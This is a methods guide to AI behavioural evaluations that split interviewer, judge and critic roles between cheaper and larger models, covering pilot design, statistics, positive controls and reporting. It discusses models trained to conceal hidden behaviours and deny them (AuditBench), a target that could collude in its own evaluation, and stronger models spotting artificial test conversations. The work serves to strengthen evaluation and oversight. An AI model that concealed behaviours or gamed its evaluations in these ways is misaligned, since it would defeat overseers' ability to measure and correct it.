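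The interviewer also followed its brief less closely. With GPT-5.5 as both target and critic, the score for keeping to the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a version with more rounds of revision, the drop was larger, and the researchers traced it to the critic. About 9 per cent of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific purpose of the test, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's, and switching the critic to Opus 4.8 restored much closer adherence. A critic that assesses only realism could make Martin more realistic by having him thank the target and leave, since many real users would do that.

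A second live model also makes it harder to separate the interviewer's faults from the judge's, as the fifth premise requires. If the filter and the judge are the same model, an odd message that the filter misses will probably pass the judge's realism check too. Rescoring with a different judge can reveal the missed message, but it can't restore messages the filter removed. To find out what the filter changed, the tester has to rerun the conversations without it.

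The target's model can give good advice about what would make it suspicious, but using it in this role also lets it influence its own evaluation. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this creates an opportunity for collusion. They saw no sign of it but didn't test for it. They also used the target's model to measure the realism win rate, so part of the gain could reflect messages tailored to that model's preferences. The drop in expressed awareness is more independent evidence because other models scored it.

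A second model may also improve the wrong part of the conversation. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave Petri's interviewer a tool for writing user messages in sycophancy tests. The tool used a large Llama model that had seen many examples of real messages. When a judge saw only the first message, the realism win rate rose from 23 to 47 per cent. When it saw the whole conversation, the tool did not improve the win rate.

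This may be because the judge still often objected to the harmful subject and the tidy way the story developed, even though its reasoning mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in only 7 per cent of cases with the tool, down from 21 per cent. Martin's conversation is open to the same objections however naturally he writes, because he moves from a bad plan to a complaint and then to a letter that would put the house at risk.

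## How to choose and check a split

A tester can't determine from published comparisons how much a cheaper interviewer will change her results, so she has to measure the change in a pilot on her own scenarios. She can check the judge in the same pilot.

### A crossed pilot

The tester picks a cheaper and a larger model for each role, interviewer and judge, and prepares 50 scenarios. Each interviewer holds one conversation with the target per scenario, for 100 conversations in total. Both judges then score every transcript, which gives 200 scores.

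A few trial conversations beforehand can rule out models that refuse the role or write unconvincing users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a trial in which six models each played the user in ten scenarios, and five experts rated the realism from 1 to 10 without knowing which model they were reading. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 and used it for every target. Realism ratings don't measure elicitation, though, so the crossed pilot is still necessary.

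Suppose the tester runs the whole pilot twice, giving each interviewer 100 conversations, and gets these elicitation rates:

| | Larger judge | Cheaper judge |
|---|---|---|
| Larger interviewer | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Cheaper interviewer | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The rate averaged over the two judges is 0.28 with the larger interviewer and 0.165 with the cheaper one, so the interviewer effect is 0.115. The rate averaged over the two interviewers is 0.24 with the larger judge and 0.205 with the cheaper one, so the judge effect is 0.035.

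On these numbers, the tester should spend her money on the interviewer. With caching, moving from Sonnet to Opus costs about twice as much per conversation for the interviewer as for the judge, but it changes the result more than three times as much. Before paying for the larger interviewer, she could give the cheaper one a better prompt or a few ready-made approaches and repeat its half of the pilot. If changing the judge had made the larger difference, she could have kept the cheaper interviewer and paid for a better judge, a clearer rubric and more human labels.

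A higher rate is not necessarily more accurate. The larger interviewer may have pressured the target into the behaviour, and the larger judge may have flagged behaviour that did not occur. The tester should therefore read conversations from scenarios where only one interviewer elicited the behaviour, and transcripts on which the judges disagree.

A judge's wrong flags and missed ones can cancel out in the total, so she should also check how many of the 26 larger-interviewer transcripts flagged by the cheaper judge are among the 30 flagged by the larger judge.

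### How much could be chance

When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. The same method works for two interviewers with the same scenarios. For each scenario, the tester subtracts the cheaper interviewer's rate over its two runs from the larger one's. If dᵢ is the difference for scenario i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of scenarios, the standard error is

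√[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

Suppose that, by the larger judge's scores, the larger interviewer was ahead by two runs in 3 scenarios, ahead by one run in 10, behind by one run in 4, and level in the other 33. The average difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 4.9, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 percentage points. The larger interviewer probably does elicit more, but the tester can't yet say whether the gain is trivial or large.

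Two runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so 100 conversations on 50 scenarios give less information than 100 conversations on 100 scenarios. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes the standard error too small. For the rate of 0.30, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points if the runs are independent and 5.6 if the two runs of each scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the runs within each scenario first, as in the calculation above, avoids this mistake.

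Repeated runs are still worth having because they show how much the results vary under the same setup. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores from model judges and used three repeats for this reason. If a judge consistently gives one system's answer to one question a low score, a single run can't distinguish that from random noise.

Stored responses can invalidate this check. The service Anand used to send requests at first answered 99.8 per cent of the repeats with exact copies of earlier answers, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Prompt caching is different because it stores only the input. Petri has an optional setting that also reuses whole responses, and a tester should leave it off when repeating runs.

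A 50-scenario pilot can reveal a large drop in success rate with a cheaper interviewer, but it can't show that the drop is close to zero. The usual formula for independent groups gives about 195 conversations per interviewer for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.18, and nearly 2,000 for a fall to 0.26. Running the same scenarios with both interviewers lowers these numbers if scenarios that succeed with one tend to succeed with the other.

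She should decide in advance how large a loss she would accept. If the limit is 5 points, an interval of −3 to 4 would justify the cheaper interviewer, while an interval of −8 to 14 would mean only that the pilot was too small to settle the question.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a target known to show the behaviour. If a tester instructs a copy of the target to flatter everyone and still measures a flattery rate of only 5 per cent, something is wrong with the pipeline.

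Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom with ten such controls. They wrote system prompts for ten odd traits, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. For each trait, they ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with its ordinary version, and they repeated the experiment three times. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, or Sonnet 3.7 for traits Sonnet 4 was already known to have. Neither the interviewer nor the judge could see the system prompt that described the trait.

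Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten traits, with or without example transcripts. In Anthropic's published results, the ordinary model's rates of defending objects and of deferring to users who were wrong were both near zero. The prompted model's rates were about 70 per cent and about 44 per cent, respectively.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model had a rate of about 65 per cent and the prompted one about 57 per cent. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the prompted one. A tester who looked only at the rates might have wrongly concluded that Bloom had missed the trait.

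To check a split, the tester can run both interviewers on the same control and its ordinary version, then compare the score gap between the two versions for each interviewer. If the cheaper interviewer's gap is small, she can have another judge score the same transcripts. If that judge finds the behaviour, the first judge missed it. If it doesn't, she should read some of the transcripts to see whether the interviewer ever set up a situation that would prompt the behaviour.

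A pipeline that finds a strong, planted behaviour may still miss a subtle one. Bloom's experiment used the same description to instruct the target how to behave and to specify what the pipeline should look for. A tendency that emerged by accident during training might not match any description so closely.

A strong control yields to most attempts, so an interviewer that gives up easily will look almost as good as a persistent one, even though it could miss most cases of a mild tendency. The tester therefore needs weaker controls too, such as a target that flatters only after the user has objected twice.

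Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built harder controls in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then talked with each version without knowing which behaviour it had. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if a judge model found the right answer among them. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times with each combination of version and tools.

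The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. It reliably identified flattery, which appears in everyday replies. But it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with another target, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when specific laws came up. A pipeline that passes a flattery control could therefore easily miss this behaviour.

Even these controls may be too easy. The researchers note that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

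### Other ways to divide the work

*A larger model writes the scenarios and a smaller one runs them.* The tester pays for the scenarios once and can reuse them with every target. Bloom supports this arrangement.

The choice of model to write the scenarios can change what the evaluation covers. When Gupta and colleagues had four models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others did. A tester who compares interviewers or targets should therefore give them all the same scenarios.

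Bloom can also produce variations on a few scenarios, for example by adding four variations of each of ten originals to make 50. Related scenarios provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 scenarios are about as informative as 23 unrelated ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a clustered standard error that accounts for this correlation.

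*TurnFlow* (2026) gives the interviewer even fewer decisions. Fixed rules choose the simulated user's next move, and the model only interprets the target's reply and writes the message. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with three inexpensive models in this role, from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Switching between them changed each target's pass rate by at most four percentage points and didn't change the ranking of the four targets. This is further evidence that a cheap interviewer distorts the results less when it makes fewer decisions, although a large model might still have produced different results.

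*A cheap interviewer runs every scenario, and a stronger one reruns the unclear cases.* Suppose the cheap interviewer runs 100 scenarios, and the judge finds the behaviour clearly present in 20, clearly absent in 50 and unclear in 30. The stronger interviewer reruns the 30 unclear scenarios, and the judge finds the behaviour in 12. This collects examples efficiently, but the total of 32 is not a sound estimate of the rate. It mixes two interviewers' results and assumes that the 50 conversations in which the behaviour seemed absent were adequate tests.

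To estimate the stronger interviewer's rate, the tester also has to rerun a random sample of the clear cases. If the stronger interviewer finds the behaviour in 8 of 10 scenarios from the "present" group and 2 of 10 from the "absent" group, the estimate is 16 + 12 + 10 = 38 per cent, with a margin of about 15 points. Running the stronger interviewer on 50 scenarios chosen at random would have given a margin of about 13 points without a first pass.

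Results from the first pass can also mislead a later investigation. In one AuditBench experiment, the investigator could read summaries of 50 Petri conversations that Haiku 4.5 had conducted and Claude Sonnet 4 had judged. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. It identified a tendency to defer to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but identified excessive concern for animals less often (in 37 runs, down from 60).

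Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of those with summaries used their questions on ideas taken from Petri. This was partly because Petri's default scenarios largely concern sabotage. A tester can reduce the risk by giving the stronger interviewer the scenario without the first transcript.

*An auxiliary model generates prompts for the investigator.* Some of AuditBench's tools let the investigator choose the first words of the target's reply, have the target write a user's message, or have it continue plain text. On their own, these tools didn't help, with success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. Investigators often failed to use them, and never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

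The researchers then had a second copy of Haiku 4.5 write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time from the investigator's hint. The software sent them all to the target and returned the results together. The investigator was the same small model as before, but it did much better when it no longer had to think of every input and send it separately, succeeding between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent of the time, depending on the tool.

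The gain was largest for targets trained on documents describing their behaviour. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the more effective training against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 points. The study didn't test how much a larger investigator would have added. Some of the tools need unusual access to the target, such as the ability to choose the first words of its reply. Meridian Labs notes that many providers restrict or forbid this.

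*Several judges form a panel.* Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, compared ways of using five judges. If every judge scores every answer, differences in strictness cancel out, but the tester can afford fewer answers. The alternative is to rotate, so that each answer gets one judge and every judge scores an equal share. With n questions and a budget of B scores per question, the variance of the average result is

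all five judges: (5σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

rotation: (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(nB)

where σ_β² is the variation between answers to the same question and σ_ε² is the remaining noise in the scores. The researchers tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with five scores per question. When a single judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51 per cent of repetitions. The figure was 27 per cent when all five judges scored each answer and 20 per cent with rotation.

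The comparison counts only the cost of judging. Rotation also required five answers to each question, while the full panel required one. A 30-turn conversation usually costs far more than an extra score, so it makes sense to have several judges read each long transcript. A tester who can afford only one score per transcript can still rotate the judges across scenarios without extra judge calls. When she compares targets, she should use the same judge for a given scenario on every target.

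Panels also have practical limits. Slater and colleagues had to leave out two conversations that were too long for one of their three judges.

### Choosing by purpose

A tester looking for any instance of a behaviour can use several cheap interviewers with different habits and let them roll back the conversation. She can accept some false alarms from the judge because she will read the highest-scoring conversations herself. Meridian Labs lets testers repeat a scenario and keep either the average or the highest score. She needs the highest, because five runs that score 2, 2, 3, 2 and 9 average only 3.6. If the cheap interviewers find nothing, she should try the strongest one available before concluding that the behaviour is absent.

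To estimate a rate, a researcher needs an interviewer that behaves like the users she has in mind. She should turn rollback off and count every valid conversation, whatever its score. A cheaper interviewer is suitable if its rate stays within the limit she set before the pilot, or if it imitates those users better than the larger one does. The money saved on the interviewer is best spent on human labels, which she needs to correct the judge's errors. The resulting rate still applies only to the interviewer and scenarios she used.

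The tester can check whether a ranking depends on the interviewer by repeating part of the comparison with a different interviewer, using a sample that covers every type of scenario. *HAS-Bench* used 60 tasks for such a check, and *TurnFlow* used 100 scenarios. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulated users for the same reason.

Adding scenarios doesn't remove a judge's preference for particular targets. Anand expresses the limit for a single judge as

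reliability = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance of the real differences between systems and σ_sj² is the variance caused by the judge favouring some systems over others. For MT-Bench's questions and six current judges, the limit was 0.80 when judges scored answers one at a time. Even with unlimited questions, about a fifth of the variation in a single judge's average scores would reflect its preferences.

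When judges compared two answers side by side instead, the limit rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A tester who uses this method should therefore show each pair in both orders. By the same algebra, if an interviewer suits some targets better than others, it will distort the ranking no matter how many conversations it holds, and only adding interviewers can average out the distortion.

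Comparing many targets also increases the risk of a false finding. Six targets make 15 pairs. If all six were the same and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54 per cent chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The evalci library corrects for this by testing all the pairs together.

### Comparisons over time

A tester who compares this year's target with last year's needs to use the same interviewer for both. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, changing the simulated customer raised the agent's score by almost nine points. A tester who had changed the agent at the same time could have mistaken that gain for an improvement in the agent.

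Replacing the judge is easier, as long as she kept the old transcripts. The new judge scores both years' conversations with the same rubric, and she compares only those scores. The same applies when she revises the rubric. Meridian Labs advises rescoring every side of the comparison with the new version.

Freezing the interviewer means fixing its exact version, prompt, reasoning effort and tools. Providers eventually retire their models, so an open model that the tester can store is safer for a long series. If she must switch, she can first run the old and new interviewers on the same targets and measure the difference in scores. This helps her compare results across the two series, though the difference may not hold for future targets.

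Ahlqvist and colleagues found that more capable models are better at recognising artificial conversations, so a frozen interviewer can also become less suitable as targets improve. The tester can run a newer interviewer alongside the old one and report the two series of results separately.

### What to report

Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. For a split pipeline, a reader needs at least the following:

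- The exact versions of the interviewer, judge and target, along with any model that wrote the scenarios or filtered the messages.
- The prompts, scenarios and rubric. Anthropic asks users to cite every Bloom result with its seed, the configuration file that describes the evaluation.
- The reasoning effort for each role, the turn limit, and whether the interviewer could roll back.
- The number of scenarios and of runs per scenario, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated runs.
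- How many conversations failed, and whether the tester dropped, reran or kept them. Refusals by the interviewer and the judge belong here too.
- How well the judge agreed with human labels, how many transcripts people read, and how the tester chose them. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than a single agreement figure.
- The results of any positive controls and of the crossed pilot, including interviewers that the tester tried and rejected.
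- The cost of the interviewer, target and judge separately, so that readers can work out what the split saved.

Slater and colleagues give a good example of how to report scoring failures. When they rescored one set of conversations, 20 of 720 judgments initially had no usable answer. They recovered 19 by repeating the requests and recorded the last as missing rather than as a "no".
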